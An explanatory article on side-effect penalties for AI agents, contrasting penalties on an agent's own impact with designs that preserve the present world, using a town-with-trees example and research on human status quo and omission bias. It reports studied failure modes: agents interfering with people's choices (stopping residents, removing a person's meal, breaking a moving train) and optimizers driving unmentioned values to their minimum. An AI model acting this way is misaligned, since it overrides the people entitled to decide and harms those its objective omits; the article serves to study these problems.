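# Penalizing an AI agent's own impact versus preserving the world as it is

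## What is the difference between limiting an agent's impact and preserving the present world?

An AI agent working on a task usually changes more than the task requires. AI safety researchers call these extra changes side effects. A common remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward when the world departs from some reference state. Designers intend some of these penalties to count only the changes that the agent itself causes. Other designs steer outcomes toward the world's current state, regardless of who would have changed it. Writers often treat the two as the same, and critics accuse both of status quo bias, which means favoring a state of affairs merely because it already exists.

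### Agents, rewards and the vase

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* describes the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, calculated with a formula the designer has written, and training pushes the agent toward the policy with the highest total reward. Researchers often add a *no-op*, an action that means doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues,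 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the shortest path. The reward formula has no term for the vase, so a delivery that breaks it scores as well as one that doesn't, and scores better if it is even slightly quicker. A robot that breaks the vase is not malfunctioning, because a formula that omits the vase assigns it no value.

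The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. The list has no natural end, and the designer would have to finish it before anything on it went wrong. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward the designer really wants into a task part and an environment part. The task part is comparatively easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task, but the environment part has to cover everything else.

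In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed a similar problem in logic, the frame problem, which is how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, these rules do not entail that it is still blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object also changes its color. Adding a rule for each pair of an action and a property it doesn't affect would fix this, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N extra rules. Logicians have since found workable ways to express that things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

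Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, liken the challenge of side effects to the frame problem, since someone must consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone. The logicians' solution to the frame problem does not carry over, because it addresses what an action does leave unchanged rather than what the agent ought to leave unchanged. A robot could correctly predict that the short route will break the vase and still take that route.

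The idea of a default might carry over. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Rohin Shah and others, argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that the missing part of the reward, which concerns the environment, is mostly a list of things not to disturb. A penalty on large changes is then a coarse substitute for that list, because a change can also be neutral or welcome.

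### Why incomplete objectives get worse under pressure

The people who first pressed for low-impact designs had larger losses in mind than a broken vase. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers an AI with a goal such as filtering the spam from an email account. Given that goal, a weak system sorts messages, but a sufficiently powerful one has more means available and could also satisfy it by shutting down the internet.

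Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little further to raise one in its objective. The eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

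Their running example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, with total value the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Its objective counts only revenue and engagement. As it raises these two at the expense of the others, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total is 20, the best possible. But its own score is still rising at that point, so it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is about 14, less than the 16 it started with.

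Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then show that the problem disappears if the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute at its initial value, because any gain on the robot's objective is then a gain for the person. This doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size. In the example just given, a system that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 cannot raise revenue and engagement together, so the total stays at 16. They therefore suggest combining the restriction with regular human revision of the objective, which leads to the best outcome in their model.

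A general limit appeals to people with this worry because nobody has to write down all of human values first. Arbital's *Low impact* expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects depends throughout on what people value. Naiff and Goel (2023) express much the same hope in *Low-impact agency* and add that the idea has proved hard to formalize.

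### The general form of an impact penalty

Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, write the reward of a penalized agent at each step as

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the reference state or course of events against which the designer measures impact. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the gap between the actual world and the baseline into a number. The weight β sets how much a unit of deviation costs relative to the task. (Armstrong and Levinstein had already written U = u − μR, which has the same shape. They also put an upper bound on u, the value of the task, so that no success could be large enough to buy off an enormous impact.)

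Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of β with a vase and an omelette. An agent can reach its destination without breaking the vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Suppose breaking the vase or the eggs incurs a penalty of 5, the route through the vase adds 1 to the agent's reward, and making the omelette adds 50. The agent then walks around the vase and breaks the eggs, which is what its owner would want. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however large its reward.

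This approach depends on β being about right. If β is too low, the agent still breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a related tradeoff in language-model agents that could grant favors on request, where some of the favors were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favors granted overall from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents gave less useful help even though the penalty applied only to harm, a much narrower target than change in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

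Developers also use written instructions to limit an agent's impact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, directs an assistant to minimize side effects such as sent emails and deleted files, especially when they are irreversible. In one example, a user wants old promotional mail deleted, and the assistant should offer to archive it instead. The document gives no formula or baseline for measuring impact. Its guidance on side effects is about the assistant's own actions and does not direct the assistant to stop other people from deleting their mail.

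### A town with 100 trees

The template does not specify the baseline, and the two kinds of design differ in which one they use. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the present state and the initial one. They rejected this as very naive because the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. They then considered comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a hypothetical, very passive policy, such as standing still. Changes that would have happened anyway appear in both futures and cancel, so in principle only the agent's own changes remain.

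In a simple example, a town has 100 trees, and the residents will cut down 30 of them unless the agent stops them. The agent has to make a delivery across town, and taking the direct path would destroy 5 more trees. The deviation measure is the difference in the number of trees standing.

One possible baseline is the starting state, the world when the agent started running, which had 100 trees. The alternative is the default trajectory, what would happen if the agent did nothing, which ends with 70 trees.

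| What the agent does | Trees left | Deviation from the starting state (100) | Deviation from the default trajectory (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct path, leaves the residents alone | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| Takes the direct path, stops the residents | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| Goes the long way round, leaves the residents alone | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Goes the long way round, stops the residents | 100 | 0 | 30 |

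For an agent on the direct path, the baseline determines whether stopping the residents lowers or raises its penalty. Stopping them reduces the agent's deviation from 35 to 5 when measured from the starting state, but increases it from 5 to 25 when measured from the default trajectory.

Both baselines give the agent a reason to spare its own 5 trees, worth 5β in either column, as designers intended. But under the starting-state baseline, stopping the residents is worth 30β, six times as much, so most of the incentive this penalty creates concerns what other people do. The agent will stop them whenever it would lose less than 30β in effort or delay by doing so.

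An *own-impact penalty* is one that designers intend to count only the agent's own changes. A *preservation design* pulls outcomes toward present or familiar states, whoever causes the change. In the town, the preservation design measures how far the world is from what it was, not just what the agent changed.

An agent *interferes* when, to lower its penalty, it stops changes that people or natural processes would otherwise have made. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) formally test for an incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero and checking whether the agent could still do better than by following its default policy. In the town, setting the reward to zero means canceling the delivery. Under the starting-state baseline, an idle agent is then penalized for 30 trees and an agent that restrains the residents is penalized for none, so there is an incentive to interfere. Under the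 default trajectory, the idle agent receives no penalty, so no policy can do better.

When the delivery is put back into the example, a small incentive to meddle remains. An agent that has felled 5 trees on its path could reduce its deviation from the default trajectory from 5 to zero by saving exactly 5 of the residents' trees. The count of standing trees would be back at 70, although they would not be the same trees. A measure that tracked each tree separately would put the deviation at 10 instead. So the choice of baseline removes most of the incentive to meddle in this case, and the rest depends partly on how deviation is measured.

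This does not settle whether the residents should fell their trees. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that the default course of events can turn out badly. They claim only that the agent did not cause those outcomes, so they do not count as its side effects. Someone who thinks the 30 trees are irreplaceable may well prefer the agent that steps in, but they want something other than a limit on the agent's impact.

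Limiting an agent's impact and preserving the present world are easy to confuse because they are equivalent when the agent is the only source of change. Without the residents, both baselines would be 100 trees, and both measures would give the direct path a penalty of 5 and the detour a penalty of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is such a setting, since the person in it can change the world only through the robot. They introduce their remedy as a restriction on the robot's impact and then formalize it as holding the unmentioned attributes constant, which is equivalent in their model. In the town, holding the trees constant means keeping 100 standing, which brings the agent into conflict with the residents, while having no impact on the trees means that 70 remain.

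## What does the status quo bias objection say?

An agent that keeps 100 trees standing against the residents' wishes seems to favor the present state simply because it already exists. Critics call this status quo bias, a term that has a narrower meaning in research on human decision making. In most of that research, people kept the existing state by doing nothing. The agent can keep the trees standing only by intervening, so applying the term to a machine requires some care.

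### How people choose when one option is already in place

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire of decision problems. Each problem came in several versions. In the neutral version, every option was new. In the others, one of the same options was already the status quo, and which one varied from student to student. If people chose purely on the merits of the options, every version would produce the same choices.

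In one problem, the students divided a highway safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. Five of 28 students (18%) chose a 70–30 split in favor of cars when it was one of four new proposals, and 25 of 48 (52%) chose it when it was the current budget. Status quo bias is this tendency to choose an option more often because it is already in place.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six such problems and fitted two lines to them:

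share choosing an option that is in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when another option is in place = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

If two options would otherwise split the votes evenly, the one that is the status quo wins by about 59 to 41. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets about 38% and each of the others about 21%. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo, relative to the share they would get if no option were.

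Another problem asked students to act as a water commissioner and divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. All the students had the same information about how much water each side needed, but they read different accounts of an earlier drought, in which the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. On average, the three groups gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. The earlier allocation influenced their answers but didn't fully determine them. An impact penalty with a moderate weight affects an agent in much the same way, since the agent trades off distance from the reference state against performance on its task.

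The effect has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, published their hypotheses and methods in advance, then repeated four of the problems with two groups of 311 and 316 American online participants. They found good support for the bias in three problems, including the highway budget, but little or none in the fourth, about the color of a new car, where the original students had shown a clear bias.

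### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Preferring the present is therefore not a bias if the present is the best option. Their test has become the standard way to argue that a preference is biased. Their example is a medically safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. Suppose someone believes that raising intelligence would make the world worse overall. The test asks whether lowering it would make the world better. A person who also answers no to that must think that intelligence is now at a level where a small change in either direction does harm. Few possible levels have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the current one did, and the person needs to explain why it does. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo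 bias.

People can often give the explanation. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body. The costs of switching may exceed the gains, which is a possible reason for the United States to keep its customary units even if the metric system is better. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid change, because unforeseen results can also be good.

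The test applies to the person who chose a penalty rather than to the penalty itself, since a formula that measures distance from 100 trees favors 100 trees by design. The formula penalizes 110 trees as much as 90, and it is reasonable to ask the designer why both are worse than the number standing when the agent was switched on. One reply is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, as Lindner and colleagues argue. This would justify favoring the current state in the same way that evolution does for the heart. The designer can also reply that the penalty is a precaution for an agent that does not know which changes people would welcome, not a claim about the best number of trees. The strength of that reply depends on how harmful the unwelcome changes are likely to be and how valuable the welcome ones.

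### Favoring what exists and favoring doing nothing

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the status quo option as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". In most human choices, doing nothing also maintains the current or previous decision. Their study looked at the health insurance plans of Harvard employees, who kept their plan unless they asked to change it. In 1986, among staff aged 32 to 41, 33.0% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12.4% of those who had enrolled in the previous two years. An earlier study had found that only about 3% of Harvard employees changed plans each year. The longer-serving staff may have been attached to their plan, or they may have been reluctant to take the step of changing it, and these figures fit either explanation.

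In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal harm from inaction. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron about a tennis player, John, who can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful 2020 replication of an experiment from the 1991 paper, with 313 participants.

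Omission bias can also lead people to accept greater harm. Baron and Ritov asked 41 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 one-year-olds, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but sometimes kills. When the vaccine would kill 5 in 10,000, 34% said they would probably not vaccinate their child. Even when it would kill only 1 in 10,000, about 20% said the same.

To tell the two biases apart, an experimenter needs a choice in which people must act to keep the existing state. Ritov and Baron used such choices in their 1992 paper *Status-quo and omission biases*. When keeping the status quo required action and giving it up did not, participants preferred to give it up. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one they could reach by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron concluded that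 what earlier researchers had called status quo bias was largely omission bias.

Maurice Schweitzer's experiments, published in 1994, confirmed only part of this. Like Ritov and Baron, he found that people favor inaction when neither option preserves the status quo. But he also found that people prefer the status quo when both options require action, an effect Ritov and Baron had not found. His results suggest that the usual experiments measure the preference for inaction and a separate preference for the status quo added together.

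Baron and Ritov's own later experiments lend this view some support. In one, 63 participants rated decisions about a pension fund on a scale from −100 to 100. Suppose the fund pays 8% this year and will pay 9% next year, while a rival fund will pay 8%. Switching funds then keeps the interest rate the same, while doing nothing changes it. By varying this year's rate, Baron and Ritov could compare ratings of the same result when it did and did not match the present. Ratings averaged 8.4 points higher when the interest rate matched, and 6.7 points higher when the unemployment rate matched in a parallel problem about trade policy. Baron and Ritov concluded that people have a bias toward the status quo that is independent of omission bias.

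The preference for inaction was less consistent. In the pension problem, 43% of participants rated inaction higher overall and 18% rated action higher, but the unemployment ratings showed no clear overall preference. When Baron and Ritov asked other participants to compare two people's decisions directly, those participants preferred inaction in both problems. Baron and Ritov could not explain why the two methods gave different results. The evidence that the two biases are distinct is therefore better than the evidence about the size of either one. Xiao and colleagues also warn against using the terms interchangeably.

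The pension experiment also shows that the phrase "existing state" is ambiguous. A person who switches funds to keep an 8% return has preserved the rate but not the fund, and Baron and Ritov acknowledge that the current fund is a status quo too. Designers of impact penalties face the same ambiguity when they choose whether to count trees or track each one.

Some psychologists also distinguish an option already in force from one that is merely preselected, like a ticked box on a form. A referee for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which vets research plans before data collection, calls a preference for the preselected option a default effect. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, approved a plan by Yam and Feldman to test this effect separately from status quo bias. "Default" has a different meaning in the work on AI agents, where the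 default trajectory need not resemble the present or anything that somebody selected.

Bostrom and Ord use a story about a poisoned water supply to distinguish the present state of the world from its default course. The poison dulls everyone's mind, and people take a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. Anyone who wants to keep intelligence at its existing level had a reason to take the treatment, and now has a reason to add more poison. If people instead leave the water alone and let events take their course, they become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord call this the double reversal test. They argue that people who accept the treatment, and who would later refuse to add poison, have a strong reason to accept enhancement even if nobody had ever been poisoned.

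In the town, the starting-state baseline favors the existing state, while the default trajectory favors inaction. Under the default trajectory, the agent is penalized for the trees it destroys but not for those it could have saved, which resembles the asymmetry in omission bias. A critic could object that the agent that guards 100 trees should intervene less, or that the agent that lets 30 fall should intervene more.

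### Four charges against a design

Critics who say that an AI design has status quo bias may be raising any of four objections, and one can apply to a design even if the others don't.

The charge of *resisting others* is that the agent works against changes that other people or natural processes would have made. It applies to a design if the agent can lower its penalty by preventing such a change. It therefore applies to the starting-state baseline in the town, where the agent lowers its penalty by 30β if it stops the residents from felling the trees. The charge holds whether or not felling the trees is a good idea, because the complaint is that the agent has taken the decision away from the people entitled to make it. It does not apply to an agent that merely leaves everything alone, however useless that agent may be.

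The charge of *resisting improvement* concerns improvements the agent itself could make. Suppose the residents have no plans to fell anything, and the agent passes an empty plot where it could plant 10 trees that everyone would like. Both baselines are now 100 trees, so under either one the penalty for planting is 10β, the same as for felling 10. Switching baselines doesn't change this, because the resistance comes from a deviation measure that counts gains and losses alike. A designer could count only losses, but would then have to specify which changes are losses, and avoiding such a list was a large part of the appeal of a general penalty.

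As with the omelette, an agent tasked with planting the trees will still plant them if the reward exceeds the penalty. The objection is therefore strongest when β is high, and when it concerns improvements that nobody thought to include in the task.

A design *overrates the present* if, with the task reward held equal, it scores the existing state above a state that the designer would agree is better, regardless of who brings about either one. Suppose the residents plant 20 trees without the agent's help. The starting-state baseline then penalizes an idle agent for 20 trees, while under the default trajectory the reference rises to 120 and the penalty is zero. The reversal test is most useful against this charge, since a designer who knowingly scores both 80 and 120 trees below 100 should have some reason for thinking 100 is best.

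Overrating the present often leads an agent to resist others, but either fault can occur alone. If an agent's measure counts only trees lost since the start, the agent still gains by stopping residents from cutting down trees, but the measure doesn't penalize a town with 120 trees. A program that only scores proposals for a human planner may rank today's town above every better one, but it can't stop anybody from changing the town.

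The *arbitrary date* charge applies when the agent's aim depends on a moment that has no bearing on what anyone wants. Suppose the residents cut down their 30 trees in March. With a starting-state baseline, an agent that starts work in February will try to keep 100 trees, and an identical agent that starts in April will try to keep 70, even though the residents want the same thing in both cases. The students in the water problem showed a milder form of this dependence when they gave the town more or less water depending on what an earlier commissioner had done.

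A design deserves this charge if moving the reference date changes what the agent protects and the designer can't justify choosing one date over another. For an agent that cleans up a river after a chemical spill, the designer might have good reason to choose the day before the spill. But the agent could still resist if the people living there later decided to dam the river.

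## Which designs pull outcomes toward the present world?

Preservation designs differ in what they preserve. The strictest keep the world as it was when the agent started, as with the agent that guards 100 trees. Others reward the agent for familiar surroundings, or treat the present state as evidence of what people want. The loosest keep the agent's behavior close to how people already act, which does little to preserve the world because people change it all the time.

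### The starting state as a target

With a starting-state baseline, the deviation in the general penalty formula is d(sₜ, s₀), the gap between the present state sₜ and the state s₀ when the agent started running. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a broader version as a rival to their own method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). The designer lists features of the world, such as the number of broken vases and the position of a toy train, and the penalty grows with the distance between their present and starting values. This favors keeping every listed feature as it was and ignores the rest. The penalty protects a vase, which stays put unless something hits it, but a train on a track changes position by itself, and the penalized agent broke the train to keep it where it was.

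The agent interferes in this way because the reference s₀ stays fixed while the world changes. Once a resident fells a tree, the deviation is one tree larger at every later step, and the formula subtracts β each time, regardless of who felled it. Designers usually add up an agent's rewards with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes each step count a little less than the one before. The lost tree therefore reduces the total by β + γβ + γ²β + …, which adds up to β/(1 − γ), or 100β when γ is 0.99. During training, the agent tries different courses of action, and those in which the tree survives score up to 100β higher than those in which it falls. The agent learns to protect the tree whenever doing so means giving up less than 100β in task reward.

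The earlier table for the town counted the deviation only once, at the end. If the penalty recurs at every step, the agent has a much stronger incentive to interfere, especially when it collects its task reward only once. An agent too weak to stop the residents would incur the penalty without interfering, so a design could look harmless in early tests and lead only a more capable agent to interfere.

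A milder version penalizes the agent for making the starting state, s₀, harder to reach rather than for being away from it. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γᵣ is a second discount factor. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of s₀. If γᵣ is 0.9 and the agent needs three steps to restore the starting state, reachability is 0.729 and the penalty is 0.271. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, so the penalty is 0 when the agent can certainly get back and 1 when it cannot.

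With γᵣ at 1, an agent in the town could plant 10 trees without penalty, since it could dig them up again, while felling an old oak would incur the full penalty. The measure separates some gains from some losses without a list of what people value. However, it also penalizes improvements that nobody can undo, such as eradicating a disease, and it still leads the agent to interfere when other people do something irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating a meal, and in their tests a penalized agent took the dish away.

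The measure also caps the penalty at 1, so breaking a hundred vases brings no larger penalty than breaking one. With a starting-state baseline, once residents cut down one old oak, the starting state is permanently out of reach and the penalty is at its maximum. The agent can then cut down more oaks without increasing its penalty.

### Robots that put everything back

Some robots learn to restore the starting state. Otherwise, someone has to put the objects back after each practice attempt, which can take up much of a researcher's day. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained robots in simulation to do this themselves. A forward policy attempts the task and receives the ordinary task reward. A reset policy then takes over and receives a high reward in states that are likely at the start of an attempt.

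The reset policy also has a veto. While it learns, it builds up an estimate Q of how much reset reward it can still collect if the robot takes a given action in a given state. Before each move of the forward policy, the program checks whether

Q_reset(state, action) > Q_min

If the estimate Q is below the threshold Q_min, the program blocks the move and the reset policy takes control. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q is the probability that the robot can put things back, and Q_min is the lowest probability the designer accepts. If several reset attempts fail, the robot asks a person to step in, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset.

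The method saved a lot of labor by reducing hard resets. A simulated arm that pushes a puck needed half as many hard resets as in ordinary training to reach the same final reward. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a substantially higher reward, because it spent less training time stranded at the bottom. In a small grid environment, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the training. But a robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than sliding a block out of reach.

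Nobody else was using the room in these simulations. If someone else were using it and moved a chair, the reset policy would be rewarded for moving it back after every attempt, because its only task is to restore the starting arrangement. If they threw the chair away, no action would lead back to the start, so Q would be low for every action and the forward policy would never run. The designer can avoid much of this by defining the start loosely. For the running robot, the reset reward depended on its position, whether it was upright and how much effort it used, so everything else could have changed without triggering a reset.

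All four charges apply to a starting-state baseline that penalizes every change, as the town example showed. The charge that the date is arbitrary is weaker for a laboratory robot than for an agent that starts work in a town on an ordinary day, because the researchers set up the robot's starting state deliberately and want it restored.

### Familiar states as a reward

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, replaced the fixed starting state with whatever the agent has become used to. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives the reward

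r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ)

where p is a statistical model of the states it has met so far in the current episode, that is, the current run from start to finish. After each step, the program adds the new state to the record and fits p again. If p gives a state a probability of 0.9, the reward is about −0.1. A state with a probability of 0.01 brings −4.6. The policy receives a summary of p as an input along with the current state, because the same state earns more or less depending on what came before it. Over an episode, the agent earns most by settling into a narrow range of states and staying there.

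In a world where nothing happens by itself, the agent can earn the familiarity reward by sitting still. Berseth and colleagues studied unstable environments, which become more disordered unless someone works against it. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling, and if the player places them carelessly, the board fills up with new patterns. Clearing rows returns the board to a familiar, nearly empty state. After 3,000 rounds of training on the familiarity reward alone, with no reward for points or survival, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing.

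The same reward taught an agent to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. It also taught simulated humanoids to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them. Two methods that reward novelty did badly in these settings. In Tetris they piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks, and on the cliff they made the humanoid jump off.

Berseth and colleagues also measured how unstable each environment was by comparing the disorder of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, their agent's states were 11.9 units less disordered than those of an agent acting at random, while a novelty seeker's were only 1.5 units more disordered. Random play was already close to maximum disorder, so an agent needed skill to keep order. In the Atari game Berzerk, their agent's states were only 2.9 units less disordered than under random play, while the novelty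 seeker's were 17.2 units more disordered. Random play in Berzerk already keeps the world fairly orderly, and the researchers expected their method to do poorly there.

An agent trained with SMiRL can leave the place where it started. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot exposed to changing weather. Building a shelter takes it through unfamiliar states for a while, but the inside of the shelter is more predictable than the outside. In one of their tests, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end, behind doors whose positions changed between episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but less later.

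SMiRL trains an agent to keep its own observations steady, so the charges apply differently. An agent used to seeing 100 trees would gain by stopping the residents from felling them, but it could gain as much by going indoors, where it no longer sees any trees. The charge of resisting others therefore holds only where stopping people is easier than avoiding them. It is serious in those cases, because the reward formula does not distinguish an enemy from a neighbor who behaves unusually. In the Doom tests, fending others off counted as success only because the source of surprise was a group of enemies.

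The agent also overrates whatever is familiar, good or bad, and avoids improvements unless they make life more predictable. The arbitrary date matters less because the reference moves with experience. If the residents cut down 30 of the town's 100 trees despite the agent, a town with 70 trees gradually becomes familiar, and the agent would then have a reason to resist replanting.

### The present state as evidence

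A pair of shoes lined up by a front door suggests that somebody in the house wants them there. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this example to argue that the state of a home is a choice its occupants have made, and that a robot can learn from it as it would from an instruction. The present state then matters as evidence of what people want, and they may want a different state.

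Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. A robot arrives in a state s₀ where a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps. The robot does not know what she did or what she wants. It represents her wishes as a set of weights θ, one for each feature of the world, such as broken vases or apples in a basket. For any θ, it can calculate how likely Alice would have been to leave the world in state s₀:

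p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every possible past that ends in s₀, of the probability of that past given θ

The calculation assumes that Alice acts roughly rationally, meaning she nearly always takes an action she considers much better than the others and chooses almost at random between actions she considers about equally good. The algorithm then adjusts θ step by step toward the weights that make s₀ most likely. Finally, the robot adds these weights to the reward it was given for its task, using a factor λ to balance the two.

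Suppose a vase stands beside the path Alice takes every morning, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have an even chance of breaking it each day. After five days, the probability that the vase is still whole is 1 in 32 if Alice doesn't care and close to 1 if she does. Seeing it intact should shift the robot's odds toward "she cares" by a factor of about 32. The carpet beside it is little evidence of her preferences, because it would look the same whatever Alice thought of it.

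The inference can also lead a robot to change its surroundings. In one test, Shah and colleagues gave a robot no task and placed it near three apple trees and a basket with two apples. The robot knew the basket had been empty earlier, so it inferred that Alice wanted apples there and began to harvest them. An agent penalized for changing the listed features did nothing. In another test, a toy train was running, but it needed a fresh battery to keep going, and Alice had already used one of her two batteries. The robot put the second battery in the train, although its task reward was only for reaching a door. The penalized agent let the train stop, because using up a battery counted as a side effect. In the town, such a robot would take fresh stumps next to a half-built school as evidence that the residents want timber, whereas with a starting-state baseline it would guard the remaining trees.

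The method assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues later used the same assumption to justify impact penalties in general, but this method applies it more precisely, because the robot infers which features people arranged and in which direction. But people can only arrange what they have the power to change. If Alice's heating is broken and the robot's model wrongly assumes that she could have fixed it, the robot will treat the cold room as evidence that she doesn't mind the cold. Jeon and colleagues warn of this kind of error, because the robot never observes what options a person had and has to guess them.

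Shah and colleagues also describe the opposite error. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but no human action put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. The algorithm also doesn't learn about accidents that Alice never had a chance to cause. When a vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the robot inferred almost nothing about vases and broke the vase while following its own route. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because it considered pasts in which she would have walked past it.

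Some pull toward the present remains. Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward is very likely to rank s₀ highest, because the algorithm assumes Alice ended up there while pursuing that reward. A robot that has no other task and has the option of doing nothing will therefore probably do nothing. When the robot does have a task, the inferred reward usually conflicts with the change the task requires, and the designer has to settle the conflict by choosing λ. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from the conditions she wanted to keep, or having the robot ask her about conflicts.

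The charge of overrating the present therefore still applies, in a weaker form. Whether the other charges apply depends on what the robot infers. It may resist other people if their wishes have changed since it made its inference, or if the town has many people who want different things. The date of the observation matters because somebody may be halfway through a plan. Shah and colleagues suspect that a robot may misread long projects if it considers too short a stretch of the past.

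The researchers had to simplify heavily, giving the robot exact knowledge of how its small worlds worked and choosing the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed both conditions by training neural networks to simulate backward from the observed state. In tests with simulated robots, the method performed fairly well using only a few observed states, and it sometimes imitated a skill from a single one. A snapshot of a running body reveals a good deal about how it was moving, but it is less clear how much a snapshot of a town reveals about what its residents want.

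### Present behavior as an anchor

The remaining designs compare what the agent does with what a reference policy would do, usually a record or model of human behavior. Staying close to how people act now still lets the world change, because people change it. Suppose the reference is a record of how the town's residents run errands. They plant things, take shortcuts through hedges and fell trees on their own land, and they never stop a neighbor from felling one. An agent that stays close to this record will change the town at about the rate they do. To keep 100 trees standing, it would have to block people day after day, and the design would penalize this heavily because the record contains nothing like it.

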